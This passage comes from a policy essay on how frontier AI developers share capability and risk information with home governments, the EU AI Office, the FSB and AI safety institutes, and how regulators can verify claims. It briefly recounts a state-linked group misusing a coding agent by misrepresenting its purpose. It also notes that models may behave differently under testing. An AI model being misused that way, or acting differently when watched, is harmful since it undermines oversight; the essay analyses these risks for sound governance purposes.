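### Influence without a legal order

The US government does not always need a licence requirement to stop a developer from sharing. In May, Bloomberg's sources thought EU use of Mythos would probably need American approval, although the directive did not yet exist and nobody has pointed to a law that required approval then. After the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on expanding Mythos 5 to international partners, and ENISA had to wait until September.

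An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government their models up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early access. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't. Whether or not the law requires it, a developer that has seen a competitor's main product disappear overnight will probably consult Washington before giving a foreign agency something sensitive.

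After the directive, Anthropic also promised to give the US government expanded early access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious ways around its safeguards, and its misuse reports before publication. These commitments don't stop Anthropic from telling foreign regulators the same things, but they mean the home government usually hears first and can object before anyone else knows there is something to share.

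### What does the EU's Code of Practice let a developer redact?

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) allows developers that sign it to redact a Model Report only where this is "required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject". The clause also covers laws outside Europe, so an American or Chinese developer can rely on its own country's laws.

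A company that redacts information because the White House phoned and asked it to keep something quiet is doing so by choice. It isn't "required" to redact, because a request is not a law. The same is true of a request like the one the National Security Agency reportedly made about cryptography research. A licence requirement is a law, but it forbids sharing only until the company gets a licence, so the Commission could fairly argue that a company that never applied was not required to redact anything.

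The US government's rules allow up to 90 days to decide on a licence application, while the Code lets a developer deliver its full report up to 15 business days after launch. A developer that expects to need a licence would have to apply about two months before launch to be sure of an answer before the report is due.

The clause covers only the Model Report. Signatories must give the AI Office their general safety framework without redactions. In reports of serious incidents they may redact only what other EU law requires them to, so the Code makes no allowance for an American or Chinese secrecy order. The drafters may not have intended this difference, but it matters because an incident involving a new hacking ability is the kind a home government might want kept secret.

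The Code also cannot override the AI Act. When the Commission demands information under Article 91, the developer has no equivalent clause to rely on.

### What if one government demands what the other forbids?

Suppose an American company sells a model in the EU, and the AI Office uses Article 91 to demand the exact instructions and tools that produced the model's best hacking performance. Then suppose the Commerce Department sends the company a letter forbidding it to give these to any foreigner without a licence. No such conflict has become public so far.

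This conflict is sharpest when the home government allows a company to sell its model abroad but forbids it to explain how it tested the model. A government could have reason to do both, since the version on sale may have safeguards that block dangerous requests, while the elicitation methods could help an attacker get the most from a model without safeguards. The June directive would not have caused the conflict in this form, because it stopped all foreign use and the Commission's powers depend on a model being on the EU market.

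The company should apply for a licence at once and tell the AI Office what it is withholding and under which law. It can still hand over the scores, the number of attempts, the computing budget, and whether results were still improving when testing stopped. Inviting Commission staff to read the instructions in California would not help, because that would be a deemed export. Suing its own government is not very promising either, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review. The company would probably have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

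The Commission could narrow its demand or raise the matter directly with the US government. It could also test the model itself under Article 92 and develop its own elicitation methods, though this would take skilled staff and time. If these steps don't resolve its concerns, it can restrict the model in the EU or fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Under US law, a wilful export violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The European fine could be far larger, but no employee would go to prison for withholding information from the Commission. Most companies would therefore withhold it and contest the fine.

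European judges might not accept foreign law as an excuse for withholding information. In 2024 the president of the EU's General Court declined to suspend a Commission demand for staff emails from the European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The subsidiaries had argued that the emails were on servers in China and that handing them over would break Chinese law. The decision was only interim, and the case was about subsidies. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in 1987, when it held that a French law against supplying evidence abroad did not prevent American judges from ordering a French company to produce it.

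So the developer bears the penalty for a dispute between two governments, and its European customers may lose the model. The AI Act requires fines to be proportionate, and a large fine would be hard to justify against a company that had applied for a licence, explained what it was withholding and supplied everything else. A company that had quietly encouraged its government to forbid disclosure would have a much weaker case for leniency.

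### China's proposed controls

On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. Some would need a licence, and China would ban the export of others, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse of AI, such as in systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and in the meantime exporters must register certain transfers abroad.

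The draft differs from the American directive on the main point, remote access. It covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Under these terms, a Chinese developer could let the AI Office query a model over the internet but might need a licence to install a restricted model on the Commission's machines.

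It is unclear whether answering a regulator's questions would count as exporting technology. China's existing rules define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a reply to the AI Office does not clearly fit any of these.

China's 2021 Data Security Law may be a bigger obstacle. It forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The AI Office might count as a law enforcement body because it can investigate companies and its findings can lead to fines, so a cautious Chinese developer would probably ask the Chinese government for approval before sharing.

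On 19 August China's justice ministry declared that the EU's cross-border inquiries in a subsidy case against the retailer JD.com were improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026). Five days later the EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information, some of them to Chinese developers. China could object to those requests on the same grounds, though there are no reports that it has.

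Only the companies and the Commission know what the Chinese developers replied. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's 2025 list of Code signatories, so the AI Office cannot expect Model Reports from them. Foreign governments learn about Chinese models largely from technical papers, published weights and their own tests. On 23 July the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a week after the model's release and before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded six or seven times. In a test based on 41 flaws in a browser component, it never reached the most severe stage, which the best American models reached 20 times on average.

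Foreign regulators can test a model from outside only while its developer offers it abroad. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If the authorities restricted access, foreign regulators would have to rely on what the developers told them, and there is little sign so far that the developers tell them much.

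### Should a home government have this power?

A home government has good reasons to control some of what its developers share. Training methods can help a rival country catch up, and a foreign regulator might leak them. Hostile states also use American models. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state got Anthropic's coding agent to do 80 to 90% of the hands-on work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Intelligence agencies may also know things a company doesn't, such as which foreign ministry has a spy in it.

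These reasons justify controlling weights, attack code and detailed training methods, but they hardly apply to a summary of what a model can do. The Chinese-linked group used a commercial product by misrepresenting the purpose of the work, and got nothing from a regulator's files.

The strongest argument against broad controls is that they leave allies exposed. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models in June without warning or a right to compensation, and more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. The damage was probably small, because the ban was short, other models remained available, and most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as missing updates. A ban during a wave of attacks would be far more serious. A ban on sharing information would be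 worse still, because defenders can more easily do without one model than prepare for a danger they haven't been told about.

Trust also suffered. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that the directive was probably a response to a security problem and should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts mostly support this, since Americans lost access too. But the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American, which did little to reassure Europeans. If foreign regulators start to suspect that Washington edits what developers tell them, they will discount even honest reassurances.

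### Would national models help?

Some countries and companies responded to the directive by promoting alternatives. The day after it was issued, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and advertised it as free of borders. Soon afterwards, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Japan's Sakana offered a model "without the risk of export controls", as Lawfare reported. These developers must have done most of the work before 12 June, so the directive affected their marketing more than their research. But CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* lists satellites, encryption and night vision among the earlier technologies where strict American controls encouraged other countries to develop their own.

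Few countries could afford to train a leading model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for such work, and that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that saved enough for one of today's best models and then took three years to build it would need 8 to 43 times as much money to match the leaders.

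They recommend cheaper measures instead: negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, using open-weight models as a fallback, sharing resources within a region, and investing in skills and basic security. They argue that open-weight models are a better fallback than many people assume, but also more vulnerable to political decisions. China could stop its developers from publishing their next model, though it could not take back copies already downloaded.

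A national model would give a country a tool for finding flaws in its own software, but its regulators would still need the developer's cooperation, their own testers, or both to learn what Mythos can do. The access guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski propose could therefore cover information too. The United States could promise its allies that even if it suspends a model abroad, it will not stop the developer from giving their regulators a summary of the model's abilities and risks. Washington would give up little by promising this, since developers already publish most of what such a summary contains.

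## What changes when the recipient is an international body?

An international body can pass one briefing on to dozens of governments, including some that the developer would never brief directly. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), for example, has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including China and Russia. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to brief the FSB's members on Claude Mythos Preview.

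### The Financial Stability Board's briefing

The FSB began collecting information about Mythos a month earlier. Its representatives discussed the model in mid-April, when many officials worried that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had so little access to it. Tiff Macklem, the Bank of Canada governor who heads the FSB's risk-monitoring committee, said the board would share what it had "so that everybody is working with the right information", according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and runs the Bank of England, said at Columbia University that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", Palyekar and Parashuraman reported for Reuters.

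Bailey asked Anthropic to present the model's capabilities to FSB members, and the Financial Times reported on 18 May that the company had agreed. Retail Banker International, summarising that report, described the subject as weaknesses in the global financial system that Mythos had identified. Payment Expert, in *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026), expected Anthropic to outline potential threats to banks. A high-level outline seems much more likely than a detailed list of weaknesses in banks' systems, because Anthropic had promised only high-level briefings to other institutions outside the United States, and as of April software makers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found.

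Nobody has publicly confirmed that the briefing took place. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* noted in May that nobody had disclosed a date, and neither side has published an account since.

The FSB's later publications don't show what its members learned, if anything. After a meeting of its full membership on 1 June, the FSB (2026) warned that powerful new models could sharply increase cyber risks, and that repairs "may add to problems if rushed or poorly executed". It did not mention Anthropic. In August Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, and asked authorities to support safe releases "on a global basis", according to the FSB's summary. In October the FSB published 12 sound practices that advise financial firms on using AI, on matters such as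 human oversight and dependence on outside AI suppliers. It had drafted them at the request of the United States, which held the G20 presidency.

An official could have written all of this from public sources. Canada's banking supervisor had already issued a bulletin on frontier AI in April, as Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reported. A private briefing could still have helped by letting supervisors ask about the published figures. For example, The Next Web cited a company test in which Mythos wrote a working attack at the first attempt in more than 83% of cases, and a supervisor would want to know which of the usual protections were switched on during the test.

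The briefing could not give anyone access to the model. In late May, Bailey said British banks still had no access to Mythos. He said Anthropic was willing to let them try it, but there appeared to be a political hold-up (Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE’s Bailey says*).

The board's members agreed in November that advanced models had increased the risks to the financial system, and made AI one of their priorities for 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). The detailed work plan, due early next year, could include regular briefings from several developers, which would be more useful than one session about one model.

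### Did China and Russia hear it?

Reports of Bailey's request describe the audience as FSB members and mention no exclusions. The FSB's members include China's finance ministry, central bank and financial regulator. Russia's finance ministry and central bank are also members, though the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the FSB's staff in Basel, barred the Russian central bank from its own meetings and services in 2022. It is unclear whether Anthropic limited the briefing to some members. A developer that briefs the full board should assume that the information will reach the Chinese government and possibly the Russian government.

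For a summary, this is acceptable and even desirable. Chinese officials could already read most of it on Anthropic's website. The world's four largest banks by assets are Chinese, and a successful attack on one would hurt banks elsewhere that were waiting for its payments. Bailey told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

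Specific findings are riskier to share with the full board, because member governments might exploit the flaws they describe. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, found that these reports also reach China's main civilian intelligence service. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, after a formal review, so a Chinese developer addressing the full board would have the same worry about the United States. There are no reports that one has done so, although an FSB spokesperson told Reuters that the board welcomed engagement with "Anthropic and other firms".

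Under the earlier comparison of benefits and leaks, sharing is much harder to justify when one member is a rival. If that member would use the information for its own attacks, the chance of misuse is 100%, however well the others guard the file. Suppose again that attack code could do €1 billion of damage and is worth €20 million to each recipient. Giving it to all 24 jurisdictions would bring at most €480 million in benefits and cause €1 billion of damage.

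Anthropic could have asked Bailey to invite only some members, but this would have harmed the FSB, which relies on its members to carry out its recommendations voluntarily. Members left out of a briefing would have reason to distrust warnings based on it. It is better to give every member the same summary and discuss the details separately with the authorities that need them.

### Wider reach, weaker guarantees

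The FSB cannot require a developer to share information. Its charter creates no legal obligations even for its members, and AI companies are not members. A developer that turned down Bailey's invitation would have risked bad publicity and perhaps pressure from national supervisors. A developer that misled the board in a briefing would not face a fine from it, whereas the European Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a formal request. A supervisor should therefore give less weight to a developer's statement at an FSB meeting than to the same statement in a written reply to the AI Office.

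The board also has less power to punish leaks. National officials are still bound by their own countries' secrecy laws, but a government won't prosecute an official it told to pass on a file. International organisations usually have immunity in national courts, so a developer might have nobody to sue. By contrast, Stanley Adams won compensation from the Commission after it exposed him as a source.

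Members may also spy on the organisation they belong to. Russia is a member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but in 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers whom it accused of trying to hack the organisation's headquarters in The Hague.

In return, the developer reaches many more governments with much less work. If five developers each briefed 24 jurisdictions separately, they would need 120 briefings, compared with five through the FSB. The FSB says its six regional groups include about 70 other jurisdictions. Briefing those separately as well would raise the total to about 470.

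These other jurisdictions probably have the most to gain. The International Monetary Fund's staff warned in May that attackers might target regions with weaker defences, and that emerging and developing countries were often short of resources (Retail Banker International). Few of those countries could get a meeting with Anthropic. But the regional groups have met in recent months in cities including Sydney, Mexico City and Maseru, Lesotho (FSB's *Cyber Resilience*), so a channel exists even if nobody has used it for this purpose.

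An official who hears a briefing in Basel and repeats it to a regional group may leave out the model version or the test conditions. Developers could prevent this by providing a short document that states both, written on the assumption that it will become public.

### What can AI institutes share with each other?

A forum of technical bodies can use details that finance officials can't. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Russia were not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK institute as coordinator.

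The institutes mostly pass on information that they received from developers or produced in their own tests. Britain and the United States have the most to offer, because they have leading developers at home or long experience of testing models. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way for these two to decide what the other members should get. It begins with information that would be useful to share, for example because it would help other institutes test models or agree on risks. The institute then applies two tests:

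1. Is the information proprietary or otherwise commercially sensitive?
2. If it leaked, could it advance AI capabilities or harm national security?

The answer to each can be yes, no or unclear, which gives nine combinations.

| | A leak would do no such harm | Unclear | A leak could do such harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not proprietary** | Share | Case by case | Withhold |
| **Unclear** | Case by case | Case by case | Withhold |
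| **Proprietary** | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

A single yes is enough to keep information out of the network, though the institute might still give it to a trusted ally.

Thurnherr calls the lowest tier "no brainers". It includes standards for testing models and managing risks, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute, and software such as Inspect, the British institute's testing platform. An institute should share these by default.

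The middle tier, called the "gray area", includes forecasts of future capabilities, unfinished safety research, and test results for models already on the market. It also includes detailed testing methods, which would help other institutes but also criminals.

The top tier is "high trust" information, which includes weights, training secrets, access to unreleased models and test results shared before release. It also includes detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, because a thief could use them to find the companies' weaknesses. Thurnherr thought less detailed incident reports might be suitable for the network.

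### Why does a result change tier after release?

Suppose the British institute tests a model in March and the developer releases it in May. In April, competitors could learn from the score about a product they have not seen, and rival governments could learn how far the developer has got. The score is commercially sensitive at that point, so the institute should withhold it. After the release, competitors can buy access and run their own tests, which removes most of the commercial reason for secrecy.

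Even after the model is released, the decision to share the result isn't simple, because a detailed version may contain things a customer can't discover, such as how the model behaves without its safeguards. The developer may also object if the institute shares it without permission. Release can also make some details more dangerous, since a description of the attacks a model is best at is more useful to criminals once they can use the model.

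The framework is harder to apply to Mythos Preview, which was never publicly released. Most competitors could not test the model themselves, so its scores remained more informative than those of an ordinary product. The British institute still published them, and later joined its American counterpart in publishing results for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The institutes have been more open, at least with headline scores, than a cautious reading of the framework would suggest.

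The network's joint work has mostly avoided the hard cases. In 2024, the British, American and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download. Later exercises compared ways of testing models in different languages and testing AI agents. These exercises help institutes learn from one another without revealing any developer's secrets. What members tell each other about unreleased models is not public.

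### Where the framework falls short

Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad, and that the right answers will change as members join or leave the network or as Britain and the United States lose their advantage. The framework also depends on how much the institutes need developers' goodwill. A developer that thinks its national institute shares too much may stop cooperating unless the law requires it to continue. The EU's membership adds to this concern because the AI Office, which represents it, can also investigate and fine developers. A company that voluntarily let the British institute test its model might worry that the AI Office would use the results to open an investigation.

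A more basic weakness is that the framework takes no account of how much the recipient needs the information. Suppose the British institute finds that an unreleased model is very good at attacking a type of equipment used in Kenyan power stations. The result is commercially sensitive and dangerous, so under the framework the institute should not share it with the network, and Kenya might learn of the danger only after the release. Britain could tell Kenya privately, but Thurnherr suggests such exceptions for trusted allies, not for the countries most exposed.

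The institute could solve much of this by sending the warning without the result. It could tell every member that models with this skill are likely to be available within two months, and that power companies should protect the equipment by then. The warning could leave out the developer's name, the score and the method. Members might guess which developer was involved, but they would learn little else about the model.

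Thurnherr also mentions a risk that institutes will rely too much on one another's research. This is a real danger with cyber tests. The British tests of Mythos Preview, for example, did not include active defenders. If every member adopted the British results, none would find out how the model performs against active defenders. Some duplication is therefore worthwhile, even though avoiding it is one of the main reasons to have a network.

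### The G7, the OECD and the United Nations

The G7 is a better audience than the FSB for sensitive briefings on financial risks because it is smaller and excludes China and Russia. Its leaders said in June that frontier models required information sharing between financial regulators, banks and technology companies, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks*. The G7 already has a group of financial officials who specialise in cyber threats and could take a fuller briefing than the FSB, but there are no reports that a developer has given them one.

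Developers report regularly to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Since 2025, companies have been able to answer its questionnaire on how they follow a voluntary G7 code of conduct for advanced AI. They describe how they identify risks, test models and protect their systems, and the OECD publishes the answers. The answers mostly cover general practices, so a central bank would learn little from them about what a particular model can do. They are useful for comparing companies, and leaks are not a concern because the answers are public.

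The United Nations receives less information from developers. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report assessing existing research. The panel has no power to demand a developer's files. A developer that wants the panel to consider a test result should publish it, which also lets other scientists check it.

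On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. It is still a proposal, and no developer reports anything under it. The G20 includes China and Russia, so the compact would have the same problem as the FSB if developers had to disclose details to every member. Members would find it easier to agree on a common form for reporting incidents, with each developer sending the sensitive parts only to the authorities that need them.

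### Would an atomic energy agency for AI be a good recipient?

Some researchers want a permanent international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an International AI Agency that would promote research, share the benefits of AI, develop safety rules and monitor whether countries followed them. It would grow out of the institutes' network and the AI summits, and countries that complied could continue to import the most advanced chips.

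Such an agency would have some advantages over the FSB as a recipient of capability information. It could employ its own technical staff, bind them to secrecy, and pay for secure buildings and computers. It would also outlast any one model or crisis. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn in their work, and an AI agency could adopt the same rule.

But Belfield's agency would mainly need other kinds of information, because it would check national systems of regulation based largely on the computing power used to train models. Belfield chose computing power because governments often discover a model's abilities only after training, or even after release. An agency could learn from records of chips and large training runs that a developer was about to produce a powerful model, but not whether the model would be good at hacking into banks.

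Computing power may also become a worse guide to a model's capabilities as training methods improve. At the rates Barnett cites, developers could need less computing power than a fixed threshold to train a model as capable as today's best within a few years at most. Belfield concedes that significant improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for the proposal.

If the agency did collect capability information, it would have to choose between broad membership and detailed files. An agency made up of allies could receive more detailed files, but it could say little about Chinese models unless it tested them from outside. If China were a member, the agency might gain access to Chinese developers, but American developers would expect anything sensitive to reach their competitors, and Chinese developers would fear the same. The agency could let only its own staff see the files, but governments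 would still compete to get their people onto that staff.

Model weights would be the most dangerous thing to give a new international agency. Belfield cites a 2024 RAND study that found no AI company's security was likely to stop organised cybercriminals, let alone a leading state. The agency would need much better security, because a copy of every leading model in one place would be a more valuable target than any single company. It would have little reason to hold copies when its staff could test the models on the developers' machines.

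Setting up a new international body would also take too long to help with current models. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957. Belfield expects the proposed institutions to take years or even decades, by which time many companies will probably have matched Mythos. The network could start sooner with a much smaller task, collecting a short notice from each developer before a major release. The notice would give the expected release date, the kinds of dangerous capabilities the developer had found, and the name of an institute that had checked the claim.

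## How can a regulator check claims without holding the dangerous details?

A regulator usually needs an answer about a model, such as whether the developer tested it properly, rather than the supporting files. Officials can check the answer without keeping those files by inspecting the developer's premises, reading documents in a secure room or testing the model through a restricted connection. They can also rely on an intermediary, or wait to receive the details until they are less dangerous. Nuclear inspectors, chemical weapons inspectors, bank supervisors and software makers already work under similar rules. All five arrangements make a leak less likely, but they leave the regulator dependent on someone else for part of the answer.

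### Inspecting the developer's premises

In an inspection, officials visit the developer, watch its staff run a dangerous test, question the people who monitor the model, and look at records on the company's screens. They take no files with them, but they can establish that the safeguards exist and that staff ran the test as the company described.

The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, has detailed rules for protecting secrets. Fear of exposing industrial secrets nearly kept some countries out of the system, so the United States offered to open its own civilian plants to inspectors. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an American government analysis, calls this offer critical to persuading Germany and Japan to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

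After the Gulf War revealed Iraq's secret weapons programme, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol, a model agreement for wider access (reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, with reasons, and the state may send its own people to accompany them. The state can also ask for "managed access", meaning arrangements to hide commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon, such as covering a control panel. These arrangements must still let inspectors obtain "credible assurance" that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

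A developer could make the same bargain. It could withhold its training code and the exact instructions for a hacking test, as long as officials could see which model it tested, how many times it ran the test and what the results were.

Nuclear inspectors have physical evidence that AI inspectors may lack. Nobody can remove a hall of centrifuges in 24 hours, and uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find long afterwards. But a company can swap one version of a model for a safer one in minutes, and the only trace may be in records that the company controls. If the developer gave the regulator a hash of the model's weights when it made its safety claim, inspectors could later check that the file they were shown was the same one. They would still have to confirm that customers were using that file.

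In October, Hungary proposed a more permanent arrangement in an informal discussion paper. According to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts would take part in development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous model. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, said on 1 December that developers' voluntary promises were not enough and that governments had to take up such initiatives.

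A developer can prepare for a one-day visit, but it would struggle to mislead a resident team for months. The team would also see decisions as the developer made them. But its members might come to think of the developer's staff as colleagues. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, limits how many years they stay at one site for this reason. Resident teams would also need many experts, who are scarce. Three at each of six developers would be 18 people, half as many as the AI Office had evaluating models in July.

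The power to stop a model is the most questionable part of the plan. It would give employees a reason to hide problems from the team, though a team with no influence would be easy to ignore. As a reasonable compromise, the team could observe and report, and the AI Office could decide what to do.

The EU would also need the home government's cooperation. An inspection avoids creating a file that could leak, but under American rules, explaining controlled technology to a visiting European can still count as an export.

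### Reading documents that stay in a secure room

Some questions require officials to read a document closely. Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a developer stopped a hacking test while the scores were still rising. A supervised reading could work like this:

1. The Office puts its question in writing, and the developer lists the documents that bear on it.
2. The developer places them in a room without phones or an internet connection.
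3. Two officials read the documents and write a short note answering the question.
4. The developer checks the note for agreed kinds of secret, such as attack code, but cannot change its conclusion.
5. The developer seals the documents and keeps them in case the officials need to return.

States have had a similar option in nuclear inspections since the 1970s. Under the standard IAEA agreement, a state can ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on its own premises instead of sending it to the agency, provided that they can readily examine it again.

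The Chemical Weapons Convention limits what inspectors may write down. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), allows plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one facility to be kept locked up there. Inspectors may not record unrelated information they come across by accident, and their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Under the same rules, an official who was checking an AI company's hacking tests and noticed the launch date of its next model would have to leave the date out of the report.

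The OPCW (2019) sorts confidential information into three classes, "restricted", "protected" and "highly protected", according to how much damage disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone. The top class can include production process diagrams and customer lists. In most inspections such material can stay at the plant, so the OPCW has no copy to protect.

Secure reading also lets a regulator check a large number of findings without seeing them all. Suppose a developer says its model has found 1,000 serious flaws, and publishes a hash of each report. The regulator picks 20 hashes at random, and a skilled reader examines those 20 reports in the room. If a fifth of the 1,000 reports are wrong, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.8^20, or about 1%. The hashes stop the developer from improving the reports after it learns which ones the regulator picked. But sampling can't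 reveal a flaw that the developer left off the list.

Chemical secrets are easier to protect this way than AI secrets. A visitor is unlikely to memorise the temperatures and pressures of a whole chemical plant, but an elicitation method might be only three sentences long. Chemical inspectors also know which substances they are looking for, so they can agree in advance which papers are irrelevant, whereas the important line in a log of a model's behaviour could be anywhere.

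Supervised reading is also a poor basis for a fine. The accused company and a judge would want to see more than two officials' notes, so the Commission might have to copy the relevant pages after all. Supervised reading works best for deciding whether there is a problem worth investigating.

### Testing through a restricted connection

A regulator can learn more from its own tests than from documents. In restricted testing, the model stays on the developer's computers, and the regulator sends it tasks through a monitored connection. A scoring program records whether each task succeeded. Any working attack code stays inside the test environment, and the regulator receives the scores.

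Chemical inspectors can accept a similar limit. When one country challenges another's compliance, the inspected country may ask that sample analysis show only whether certain listed chemicals are present. This lets the inspectors check for those chemicals without learning what else the plant makes.

The regulator must decide whether to test the model with its safeguards switched on. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the British and American institutes disabled the American models' system-level safeguards when comparing them with Moonshot's Kimi K3. The results therefore show what those models could do at their most capable, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. A regulator that wants to know both has to test once with the safeguards on and once with them off.

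The regulator also has to run enough attempts. A model that fails all 10 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of 26%, because a model with that rate fails ten times in a row in about one of every 20 sets of ten attempts. After 100 failures in a row, the same reasoning lowers the highest plausible success rate to about 3%. Running that many attempts need not be too expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March figure from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre of about £65 for a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company, so 100 attempts would cost about £6,500, though a newer model might cost more.

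The chemical comparison fails here because a model's score, unlike the presence of a chemical in a sample, depends on how well the testers draw out its abilities. A regulator that does this poorly might wrongly conclude that a model is harmless. The developer could instead run the regulator's secret tasks, using its own best instructions and tools without showing them to the regulator. The result would be close to the model's best, but the regulator would have to trust that the developer had really tried.

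No arrangement can guarantee that a model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. Virkkunen told European Newsroom in October that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing needed highly qualified specialists and enough time. Restricted testing can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a dangerous ability exists than that it doesn't.

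### Trusting an intermediary

A regulator without specialists can ask an AI security institute or an outside auditor to review the full evidence. The developer gives this intermediary its test results, methods and findings, along with a version of the model without safeguards. The intermediary tells the regulator whether the developer's summary is accurate and what it leaves out. It also answers any further questions from the regulator without passing on the underlying files.

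Bank supervisors have done something similar for decades. When a bank operates in several countries, its home supervisor usually oversees the whole group and shares conclusions with supervisors elsewhere, often through a joint committee called a college. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive binds the supervisors' staff, auditors and experts to secrecy. They may generally disclose confidential information only in a summary or aggregate form that does not identify individual banks, though supervisors may exchange information with one another. EU supervisors can agree to exchange information with non-EU countries only if those countries guarantee equivalent secrecy, and they need another member state's express consent to pass on information that came from it.

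The consent rule would suit AI institutes. Britain's institute could tell the AI Office that a model was dangerous, knowing that the Office would not pass this on to another government without the institute's consent.

The rule on anonymous summaries would work less well for AI developers. The EU has thousands of banks, so a statement that "one medium-sized bank has weak controls" reveals little. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so most experts could guess which one was meant by "one leading developer has weak controls".

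Bank supervisors also have more to offer one another. French and German banks operate in each other's countries, so each country's supervisor needs information from the other. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so a European regulator has less information to offer in return. A bank's home supervisor can also legally compel it to answer, while an AI institute often depends on a developer's goodwill. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give Britain's institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

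An intermediary from the developer's own country may also want to protect a national company. After the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed in October 2008, the head of the Dutch central bank complained that Iceland's authorities had misled him about the bank's condition. A European regulator might have similar doubts about an American institute's assessment of an American developer, or a Chinese institute's assessment of a Chinese one. It could ask institutes in two countries to check the same claim, but then a second institute could leak the dangerous details.

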